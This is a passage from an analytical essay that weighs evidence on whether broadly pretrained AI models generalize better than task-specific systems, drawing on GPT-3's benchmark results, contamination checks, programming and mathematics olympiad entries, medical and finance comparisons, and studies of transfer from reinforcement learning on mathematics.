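Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. They found two of 2,000 subtraction problems. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests flawed calculation rather than recall of stored answers.

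This is good evidence that GPT-3 had learned more than a list of sums, but its method was not the one taught in schools. If it had got each digit right independently, its 80.2 percent accuracy on three-digit additions would imply about 93 percent accuracy per digit. It should then have solved about 75 percent of four-digit additions and 69 percent of five-digit ones. Its actual accuracy was far lower, so its method must have worked much less well on longer numbers. GPT-3's arithmetic therefore falls somewhere between the two extremes in the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky about memorized patterns, because it generalized to new sums of a familiar length but only weakly to longer ones.

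### Larger models gained more from examples

If GPT-3 learned to use examples during pretraining, a larger model might be better at it, and Brown and colleagues found that this was often true. On the task of restoring moved letters, 100 examples raised the smallest model's score by 4 points, the 13-billion-weight model's by 25 and the full GPT-3's by 34. On LAMBADA, the few-shot format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points but raised GPT-3's by 10. They also found that, averaged over 42 tests, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did, though they warned against treating this average as a rigorous measure.

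There were exceptions. On TriviaQA, the examples added almost 16 points to the 13-billion-weight model's score but only 7 to that of GPT-3, which already did well without them. No model of any size could spell words backwards, even with 100 examples, and GPT-3 got only 0.4 percent right. This may be partly because the models read tokens, which are often whole words or large parts of words, rather than single letters.

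This trend matters to Ngo's argument because it concerns efficient learning, the second of his three meanings of generality. The larger models knew more, and on many tasks they also benefited more from the same few examples, although nobody had designed them to.

### Had the models seen the tests before?

Web pages used for pretraining may contain test questions, and sometimes the answers. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues measured the share of eight-word sequences in each test that also appeared in GPT-2's training data. The average was 3.2 percent. The tests overlapped more with their own training sets, at 5.9 percent on average. Removing every overlapping LAMBADA passage lowered GPT-2's accuracy only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent.

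The risk that test questions had appeared in the training data was greater for GPT-3, whose training data was about a hundred times larger than GPT-2's. OpenAI tried to remove the tests from the data beforehand, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues instead made a "clean" version of each test by dropping every question that shared a sequence of 13 words with the training data, then compared the model's scores on the clean and original versions. This removed more than half of the questions from a quarter of the tests, but most scores barely changed.

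They looked more closely at the suspicious cases:

- In three reading tests, over 90 percent of the questions were flagged. In every case that Brown and colleagues inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the question and answer.
- GPT-3 had seen 132 of the Winograd questions in a different format. Its score was 2.6 percent lower on the clean ones.
- On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, the clean score was 3 points lower. A model 25 times smaller had a similar drop, which suggests that the clean questions were simply harder.
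- Five language-modeling tests, including four based on Wikipedia, were almost entirely in the training data, so Brown and colleagues didn't report results for them.

These checks make it unlikely that memorized answers account for most of GPT-3's scores. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the clean questions could have been easier than the rest, which would hide an effect of memorization. But this is unlikely to have happened on so many tests.

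However, a search for matching words cannot show whether GPT-3 had practiced the same kind of task. Radford and colleagues had trained GPT-2 on web pages because those pages contain examples of such tasks. So the checks rule out copying, but they don't show how different the test tasks were from what the model had already done.

### The first MMLU results

Four months after the GPT-3 paper, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) published a much broader test in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. The test, now known as MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 percent on average.

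GPT-3 got 43.9 percent with five examples per subject and about 37.7 percent with none. The three smaller versions that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, the largest with 13 billion weights, all scored within about one point of chance. People without special training, recruited online, got 34.5 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get about 90 percent, each in their own subject.

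GPT-3 had broader knowledge than an ordinary person but was not close to expert level in any subject. It scored highest on US foreign policy (69 percent) and lowest on college chemistry (26 percent). It did better on college medicine (47.4 percent) than on elementary mathematics (29.9 percent), though people usually learn elementary mathematics first. It could complete a sentence explaining that multiplication comes after parentheses, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Hendrycks and colleagues speculated that it picked up facts more easily than procedures.

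UnifiedQA, a smaller model with 11 billion weights, did better. Its developers had fine-tuned it on other question-answering datasets, and it scored 48.9 percent on MMLU without training on the test. This is evidence that what it learned from those datasets transferred to MMLU. It also suggests that broad pretraining works better when developers add some training on related tasks, which makes the contrast between Ngo's two approaches less sharp.

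Hendrycks and colleagues also made a version of Ngo's data argument. There are fewer than 5,000 practice questions for the American bar exam, and they thought it implausible that a model could learn all of law from so few, so it would have to learn most of it during pretraining. They tested both methods on RoBERTa, a small model with 125 million weights. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 extra law questions brought its accuracy on professional law to 32.8 percent. Further pretraining on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases before the same fine-tuning raised this to only 36.1 percent. The gain may have been small because the model lacked the capacity to benefit more.

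### Do examples teach a task or identify it?

When GPT-3 translates a French sentence after seeing a few examples in its prompt, it is clearly using an ability it already had, and the examples only indicate which ability to use. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues described a spectrum from recognizing a task seen in training to learning a completely new skill, and thought that GPT-3's place on it probably varied from task to task.

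*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this by giving models examples with random labels. A normal prompt might contain 16 film reviews, each correctly labelled "positive" or "negative". With random labels, a glowing review was as likely to be labelled "negative" as "positive". If the models were learning the task from the examples, this should have ruined their performance. Instead, accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all the models tested, including GPT-3. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

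Other changes to the examples hurt performance more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. So the models did use the examples, but mainly as a guide to the kind of text, the possible answers and the answer format.

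Min and colleagues cite a theory that would explain this, in which the model uses the prompt to infer a task it already knows. In simplified form:

P(answer | prompt) = Σₜ P(answer | question, t) × P(t | prompt)

Here t stands for each task the model learned in pretraining. The first factor is the probability of the answer if t is the task, and the second is the probability that t is the task, given the prompt. A list of film reviews labeled "positive" and "negative" makes it very likely that the task is to classify reviews by sentiment, even if half the labels are wrong. Once the model has identified the task, it can rely on what it learned in pretraining and ignore the labels.

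The experiment is limited because it used familiar tasks, such as judging opinions, detecting hate speech and spotting paraphrases, for which a model can work out the right answers without the labels. It couldn't do so for a task absent from its training data. GPT-3 scored 3.7 percent on moved letters without examples and 37.9 percent with 100. That gain is hard to explain unless the examples taught it something, although Brown and colleagues could not be certain that its training data contained no such puzzles. In Min and colleagues' own results, one model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks when every label was wrong.

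Later work found that model size also matters. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues swapped the labels in the examples, marking every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive". Small models mostly kept giving the usual labels. The largest models tended to give the swapped ones, which they could only have learned from the prompt. The most reasonable conclusion is that examples mostly identify the task when it is familiar, but can also teach a new rule if the model is large enough and the rule is simple.

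For Ngo's purposes, made-up tasks are better evidence than tasks a model recognizes from its pretraining. A model that recognizes a task is still useful, and nobody had to build a dataset for that task. But the model may have had a lot of practice at it, so its success is weak evidence that AI can do jobs for which there are few examples. GPT-3's results on the made-up tasks were modest.

### What could a careful reader conclude in 2020?

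The strongest conclusion was that a single model, trained only to predict text, could do dozens of short text tasks to some degree without fine-tuning, and could match or beat specially trained systems on a few. Performance had improved quickly since GPT-2. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 4.1 to 29.9 percent in about a year, and the score for translating French into English rose from 11.5 to 39.2, although GPT-3's training data also contained much more French. One review published by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, called the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), "seminal" and credited GPT-3 with an impressive understanding of language.

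It was also reasonable to expect larger models to do better, since performance had improved fairly smoothly across eight model sizes. But Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up text prediction alone would run into limits, and they suggested adding reinforcement learning, goals learned from people, and other kinds of data such as images.

GPT-3 also still needed far more text than a person does. Its 300 billion training tokens amount to roughly 210 billion words, nearly 400 times the 550 million or so that someone takes in by hearing or reading 30,000 words a day for 50 years. GPT-3 needed few examples for a new task only after all this training, so its results gave little evidence about fields in which people have written almost nothing down.

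The tests were also very short. GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,400 words, including the prompt and its answer. People who tried to tell its 500-word news articles from real ones were right only 52 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, but in longer passages it tended to repeat or contradict itself. Nobody could have used it as it was for a project lasting several days, so the papers include no results on coherence over long periods, the third of Ngo's meanings of generality.

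Finally, GPT-3 only produced text. Brown and colleagues noted that a useful assistant might be better thought of as taking actions toward a goal than as making predictions, and that GPT-3 had no experience of the physical world. None of their tests required it to make a decision, see the result and change its plans, which is most of what a chief executive does.

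## Have general models overtaken systems built for one task?

In 2020, a model fine-tuned for a particular language task usually scored higher on it than GPT-3. General models have since overtaken specialized systems in mathematics and on tests of medical knowledge. In programming contests, the lead has switched between general and specialized systems more than once. Specialized systems were the first to do very well at playing chess, predicting protein structures, forecasting weather and driving.

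Many newer systems are only partly specialized. AlphaZero started from random weights and learned one game, but most systems that developers now build for one task start from a general pretrained model and add training or hand-written procedures. If a general model beats such a system, the additions were probably unnecessary, but the result isn't evidence about the value of pretraining, because both systems had it.

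### Programming contests

OpenAI tried both approaches on the same problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem is divided into subtasks that earn partial credit, and contestants can submit up to 50 solutions per problem.

OpenAI's model o1 had learned through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. For the 2024 contest, OpenAI built a specialized version called o1-ioi, which it described in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It first gave o1 more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, then added a hand-built procedure for choosing what to submit:

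1. The model writes 10,000 candidate programs.
2. It also writes test inputs, and the system groups together programs that give the same outputs on all of them.
3. A scoring formula ranks the groups, with penalties for failed tests.
4. The system submits programs from the top groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

o1-ioi entered the contest live and scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection procedure, it scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. So o1-ioi could write many of the right programs but often failed to pick them out.

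OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, the successor to o1, without splitting them into subtasks. It sampled 1,024 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation. o3 scored 396 points. It had learned to do some of the checking itself. When a program was hard to verify, it often wrote a second one that was slow but simple and compared their outputs.

Ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, separate the effects of the different changes:

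| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without training in long reasoning | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with extra programming practice only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Extra training on programming added 134 points to o1's rating, and the hand-built procedure added another 407. The next general model was rated 510 points higher than the resulting specialized system.

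The comparison between o3 and o1-ioi is confounded, because o3 had far more training compute than o1 and the version that took the IOI test had newer data. o3 probably also had plenty of programming practice, since writing programs is the most natural way for a model to learn to check one program against a slower one. The result shows that o3 no longer needed the hand-built procedure, but not that it could have succeeded without the practice.

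In 2025, OpenAI entered the IOI without training a model for it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI reached a gold medal score with several general-purpose models and a much simpler selection procedure. The best of these models had just done equally well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI used it unmodified. At that year's world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, OpenAI's general models solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the models chose which solutions to submit, with no procedure built for the contest.

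### The return of specialized programming systems

Hand-built procedures remained in use because they let weaker models catch up. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that reached gold on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. Like o1-ioi's procedure, this one generated many programs, grouped them by behavior and ranked the groups.

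A specialized system then outscored every human contestant at the 2026 contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built the system, Ultra-CC, from Nvidia's general model Nemotron-3-Ultra. They collected 22,000 contest problems and fine-tuned the model on solutions that a stronger general model, GLM-5.2, had written for such problems. Ultra-CC scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human contestant scored 498.27. Ficek and colleagues believe it is the first AI system to beat the top contestant on any set of IOI problems. They ran it during the contest under the same time, internet and submission limits as the students, but unofficially, without supervision, and on up to 760 advanced AI chips.

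Much of the result came from a procedure called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system submits ten that differ from one another. The contest returns a score for each subtask, and the model sees these scores and three of its earlier programs before it writes the next batch. For the last round of the live contest, Ficek and colleagues raised the number of programs to 1,000 and ranked them with tests the model had written.

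On single attempts at the 2025 problems, without any of this, the specialized models were weaker than the best general one:

| Model | Type | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano (30 billion weights) | General | 21.7% |
| Nano-CC | Nano specialized for contests | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion weights) | General | 45.5% |
| Ultra-CC, trained on GLM-5.2's solutions | Ultra specialized for contests | 59.4% |
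| GLM-5.2 | General | 66.0% |

Specialization more than doubled the small model's score, putting it above that of a general model 18 times its size. But Ultra-CC scored lower than GLM-5.2, the model that wrote its training examples. Ficek and colleagues then compressed Ultra-CC to make it 3.7 times faster, which reduced its score to 52.8 percent but let it write enough programs in the time available. GLM-5.2 might have done even better in the contest with the same procedure if it could have run fast enough. The 2026 result is therefore good evidence for specialized procedures but weaker evidence for specialized models.

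### The mathematical olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each, which contestants solve in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the two specialized systems that DeepMind entered in 2024. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, and AlphaProof handled the other problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

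AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning method. People had written too few proofs in Lean to train it well, so DeepMind fine-tuned its general model, Gemini, to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. AlphaProof then spent weeks trying to prove or disprove millions of statements. It trained on each proof that passed the computer's check, which helped it solve harder problems. During the contest, it kept training on variations of the problems.

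The two systems solved all but the two combinatorics problems out of six and scored 28 points, one short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds, but some of the others took up to three days.

A year later, DeepMind entered a version of Gemini with Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that the model solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. OpenAI announced the same score for its own experimental model.

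The general approach needed less human help and less time. But the systems faced different problems in the two years, and the 2025 models had another year of progress behind them. DeepMind had also prepared Gemini for the contest, using new reinforcement learning techniques with theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and general hints on approaching olympiad questions. By comparison, the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.5 percent on the olympiad's problems, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*.

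The hints and solutions may not have been necessary to win the medal. Vinay Ramasesh, a DeepMind researcher, said that a Deep Think system got the same score without olympiad problems or contest-specific instructions. But a model can train heavily on mathematics without seeing any olympiad material, so his statement doesn't show how much general training in mathematics mattered.

The same question applies to OpenAI's model. Willison reported that Alexander Wei, one of its developers, attributed its score to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation, not to a "narrow, task-specific methodology". But Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* describes a three-person team that set out, a few months before the contest, to use olympiad problems to train a model to write proofs. Both accounts can be true, because a training method can be general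 even if many of the practice problems are mathematical.

In 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on that year's IMO problems. NDTV reported that only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved this.

### From contests to open problems

By then, general models had moved on to research mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a collection of extremely hard problems whose answers a program can check. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its 2026 flagship model, Astra scored 97.6 percent on it, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.8 percent and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.0 percent. These models also write software and operate computers.

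Astra also helped prove new results about prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240. With Astra's help, it fell to 186.

General models have also settled several famous questions:

- **The unit distance problem.** Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. An internal model found better ones. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model that nobody had trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem in particular.
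- **Ten problems in mathematics and computer science.** An internal version of Astra solved ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that each solution cost under $2,000, but that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success.
- **The Navier–Stokes problem.** These equations describe how fluids move. In September 2026, a more advanced internal model proved that a fluid which starts out smooth, with a smooth force acting on it, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.
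- **The Riemann hypothesis.** In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved this conjecture. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed its steps with several proof checkers.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, or copies of the model working at the same time, produced around 130 billion tokens and found the Navier–Stokes proof in about 88 hours. The internal model has no public price, but at Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, those tokens would cost about $6.5 million, over 3,000 times the $2,000 limit for each of the ten problems.

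People also steered the search by giving different groups of agents different versions of the problem. When a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI's researchers moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Most of these steps would also work for a problem in another branch of mathematics.

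Alpöge acted more like a collaborator. According to his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he had Claude start with an easier version of the mathematics, then steered it toward a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end. Earlier work on the hypothesis needed less expert guidance. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Claude improved a related bound in a day and a half by coordinating about 60 subagents, after Anthropic employees told it to "take a real stab" at the problem and "believe in yourself".

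So the models were general-purpose in that they could do many other kinds of work, and their developers hadn't built them for these particular problems. But they had probably had considerable practice at mathematics. The subject suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each result, because computers can check many mathematical answers automatically. AlphaProof learned this way, and general models can too, alongside their other training.

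General models have also taken over some of the formal proof work that AlphaProof was built for. GPT-6 Astra translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verified it in 17 hours.

### Medicine and finance

The first medical language models, such as PubMedBERT, which learned from medical research papers, had a clear advantage over general models of similar size. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether specialized models still had this advantage over GPT-4. A foundation model is a broadly pretrained model that people use or adapt for many tasks.

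The specialist was Med-PaLM 2, which Google made by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions. It also used elaborate prompts, with up to 44 calls to the model per question. Nori and colleagues did not change GPT-4's weights and instead developed a prompting method called Medprompt. For each exam question, Medprompt adds similar questions from the test's training set to the prompt, along with GPT-4's own explanations. It then asks the question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and takes the most consistent answer.

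GPT-4 with Medprompt got over 90 percent on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It made 27 percent fewer errors than the best specialist model, which implies the specialist scored about 86 or 87 percent. It set records on all nine datasets in the comparison. Nori and colleagues kept a fifth of each dataset hidden while they developed the method, and GPT-4 did slightly better on the hidden questions than on the rest, so they probably hadn't tuned the method too closely to the test.

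However, Medprompt drew on thousands of practice questions for the same exams, though it didn't use them to change GPT-4's weights. GPT-4 may also have been stronger than PaLM 2 to begin with. To measure the effect of specialization alone, Nori and colleagues would have had to fine-tune GPT-4 on medical questions and compare the result with the original.

Finance has a similar history. Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT in March 2023, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4. BloombergGPT had 50 billion weights, and just over half of its training text was financial. When Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared the two models later that year, GPT-4 did better on most of the financial tasks without any fine-tuning. GPT-4 had probably used far more compute, so this result doesn't show that training on financial text is useless for financial work.

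Newer medical results compare general models with each other. On HealthBench Professional, a test of health-related work, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4 percent and Claude Fable 5 60.9 percent. OpenAI ran the test and graded the answers with one of its own models. Both scores leave plenty of room for improvement, and a medical version of one of these models might well do better.

### Where specialized systems came first

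Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, more than twenty years before GPT-2. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, trained on roughly 170,000 known structures, predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments. In 2023, DeepMind's weather model GraphCast, trained on 39 years of weather records, beat a leading conventional forecast on about 90 percent of the measures tested.

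All three tasks have a precisely defined answer and either plentiful data or a perfect simulator. People can put little of the necessary knowledge into words. An experienced forecaster couldn't write down how air pressure at a million points will change in the next six hours. A general model that learns mostly from text therefore starts with less of an advantage than in law or medicine. Specialized programs can also need much less computation. A chess program examines millions of positions a second, whereas a language model would have to generate many tokens for each one.

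Robots are a harder case because developers have little data for any task. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute compared robot-control models pretrained on many tasks with ones trained from scratch on a single task. After fine-tuning on a task, the pretrained models succeeded more often, were more robust, and could learn complex new tasks from a fraction of the data. This is better evidence for transfer than the olympiad results because both kinds of model were trained on the same final task.

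General models can now control robots without fine-tuning, but only on basic tasks. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, calls GPT-6 Astra the first publicly released model of its type to learn from both first-person videos and recordings of people operating robots remotely, so its success can't be credited to text alone. Vedder thinks today's robot models are still unreliable and that people can't keep correcting them by hand for every new task. He expects developers to recreate real situations in simulators, train the models there with reinforcement learning, and then return them to the real world.

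### How well did Ngo's forecasts do?

Ngo expected direct training to produce superhuman self-driving cars well before generalization did, and he seems to have been right. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, within weeks of Ngo's report. Its cars rely on sensors, detailed maps and years of driving data. Waymo's own studies have since found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. However, some newer driving research also starts from general pretrained models.

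Ngo's forecast about mathematics is harder to judge. He thought direct training might automate most of the work if developers could gather the right data. AlphaProof supports this, since it solved three of the six olympiad problems, including the hardest, after DeepMind created the data it lacked. But general models then overtook it and proved major open conjectures. Ngo was probably right that heavy practice would achieve a lot in mathematics, but the models that benefited most from it could also do many other things.

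This doesn't refute his 2021 prediction that AI could become superhuman at proving theorems without being very general. Developers had commercial reasons to add mathematical training to models they could also sell for programming and office work. A system that did only mathematics might have reached the same results with a similar amount of compute.

Nobody has properly tested his condition about data in law and medicine, because developers largely turned to general models instead. Niko Grupen of Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, called Astra a significant improvement on complex legal tasks, though OpenAI published the comment to promote the model. Automating most of either profession would also take more than doing well on legal documents and medical questions, since lawyers appear in court and doctors examine patients.

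### Why a win for a general model does not prove transfer

A general model may outperform a specialized one because it is larger or was trained more on the task. Only gains that come from training on other tasks would count as transfer.

The contest results don't separate these causes. o3 had more training compute than o1-ioi, Gemini Deep Think had extra training in theorem proving, and OpenAI says Astra received "targeted training for professional environments". Many of these models may be broad because their developers trained them on many tasks, which is partly the task-based approach applied within a single model.

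When developers started from the same model, specialization usually helped. Extra training on programming improved o1, and fine-tuning improved both Nemotron models. Where general models outperformed specialized systems, it was mostly because they were newer, larger or better trained. A company that needs the best result today often still has to specialize, though it may not need to if it can wait a year.

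A win for a specialized system doesn't disprove transfer either. Ultra-CC and AlphaProof both began with pretrained language models, and Ultra-CC also learned from a general model's solutions. Ficek and colleagues found that 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised the original Nano model's score on the 2025 IOI problems from 21.7 to 24.9 percent, whereas learning from another general model's solutions raised it to 46.7 percent. Much of their specialized systems' skill at programming contests came from general models.

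## Does training on mathematics and code improve other abilities?

General models became strong at mathematics and programming partly through extensive practice at both. Step 5 of Ngo's argument also requires that skills learned from tasks with plenty of data carry over to tasks with little. Few subjects have as much usable practice data as mathematics and code, so if this kind of transfer is common, training on them should improve other abilities.

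Most training on mathematics and code is now reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, called it the major new stage of training that year and wrote that it leads models to develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists it as one of three main methods developers use after pretraining, along with fine-tuning on worked examples and training on human preferences.

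### How verifiable rewards work

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value. For the list [5, 5, 4], the right answer is 4. Training on this problem goes roughly as follows:

1. The model reads the problem and writes several attempts, say eight. Each consists of some reasoning followed by a program. The model picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
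2. A verifier, which is an ordinary program, runs every attempt on tests that the model can't see. An attempt that sorts the list and takes the second number from the top gets [3, 1, 2] right but returns 5 for [5, 5, 4].
3. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of the eight pass.
4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the score for attempt i is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so passing attempts score +1.73 and failing ones −0.58.
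5. The algorithm changes the weights so that the tokens in passing attempts become more likely and those in failing attempts less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

The model then moves on to other problems. If all eight attempts at a problem pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so developers look for problems that the model solves some of the time.

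Nobody shows the model a correct solution or tells it which part of an attempt was good. Habits spread if they tend to occur in attempts that pass. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait grows in proportion to its covariance with reward. If three of the eight attempts try out a list with repeated numbers, including both of the passing ones, the covariance is 2/8 − (3/8 × 2/8), or about 0.16, so the habit becomes more common. A joke in the comments would spread too if both passing attempts happened to contain one, but a habit that appears in no attempt can't spread.

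The method mixes Ngo's two approaches. Pretraining teaches the model English and Python and gives it enough skill to pass the tests occasionally. Without it, the attempts would be strings of random tokens, the reward would always be 0, and training would never get started. (AlphaZero could start from random weights because even a game between two very weak players has a result.) The model then practices on tasks that developers chose, as in the task-based approach. A task suits this practice if the model can start again as often as it likes, attempts take few resources, and a program can score them, none of which is true of running a real company.

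### Training on mathematics alone

The cleanest way to look for transfer is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion weights. They used about 47,000 mathematics problems and trained the model in two ways. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Another did reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a reward for right answers. The scores below are percentages:

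| Test | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
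| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies improved greatly at mathematics. The copy trained by imitation got worse at programming and on all four tests that need little reasoning, but the copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test.

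Huan and colleagues sum this up in a transferability index. For each group of tests, they take the average relative gain:

ΔR = average of (new score − original score) / original score

The index is the gain in another group divided by the gain in mathematics, times 100. For the reinforcement learning copy, the relative gains in mathematics are 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, averaging 1.76. Its relative gains on the last four tests in the table are 1.82, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.14, averaging 0.52, so the index is 29.3. For the imitation copy, the index is −41.2.

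Most of the 29.3 for reinforcement learning comes from CoQA, where the original model scored only 10 percent, probably because it didn't answer in the expected form. GPT-2, a far weaker model, scored 55 on the same test in 2019, though on a more lenient measure. Without CoQA, the index for reinforcement learning falls to about 5, while the index for imitation stays near −37. The evidence that imitation harms other abilities is therefore stronger than the evidence that reinforcement learning improves them. Some of the damage from imitation may also be due to answer format, since HaluEval uses yes-or-no questions, and always giving the same answer should score much higher than 2.3 percent.

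ACPBench, the planning test, has a similar problem. Huan and colleagues trained a third copy to imitate solutions written without long reasoning. Its mathematics scores rose by only about 5 points on average, but its ACPBench score rose from 10.7 to 69.3 percent, so better mathematics can't explain that gain. Dividing this copy's gains on the other reasoning tests by its small gain in mathematics gives an index of 741.5, which is hard to accept as a measure of transfer.

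The LiveCodeBench results are much better evidence. The original model could already program to some extent, and practice at mathematics alone raised its score by 11 points, while imitation lowered it by 8. This is the sort of transfer that Ngo's argument depends on, though mathematics and programming are closely related.

Imitation did so much harm because a model that imitates has to copy every word of somebody else's solution, including the mannerisms. Huan and colleagues compared the tokens each copy wrote with those the original model would have ranked highest. On a logic puzzle, 15 tokens had shifted in rank for the reinforcement learning copy and 390 for the imitation copy. For an email resigning from a job, the numbers were 14 and 158, and many of the imitation copy's shifted tokens were words like "wait" and "alternatively", because it had learned to deliberate as if doing mathematics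 even when writing an email.

### How far does the transfer reach?

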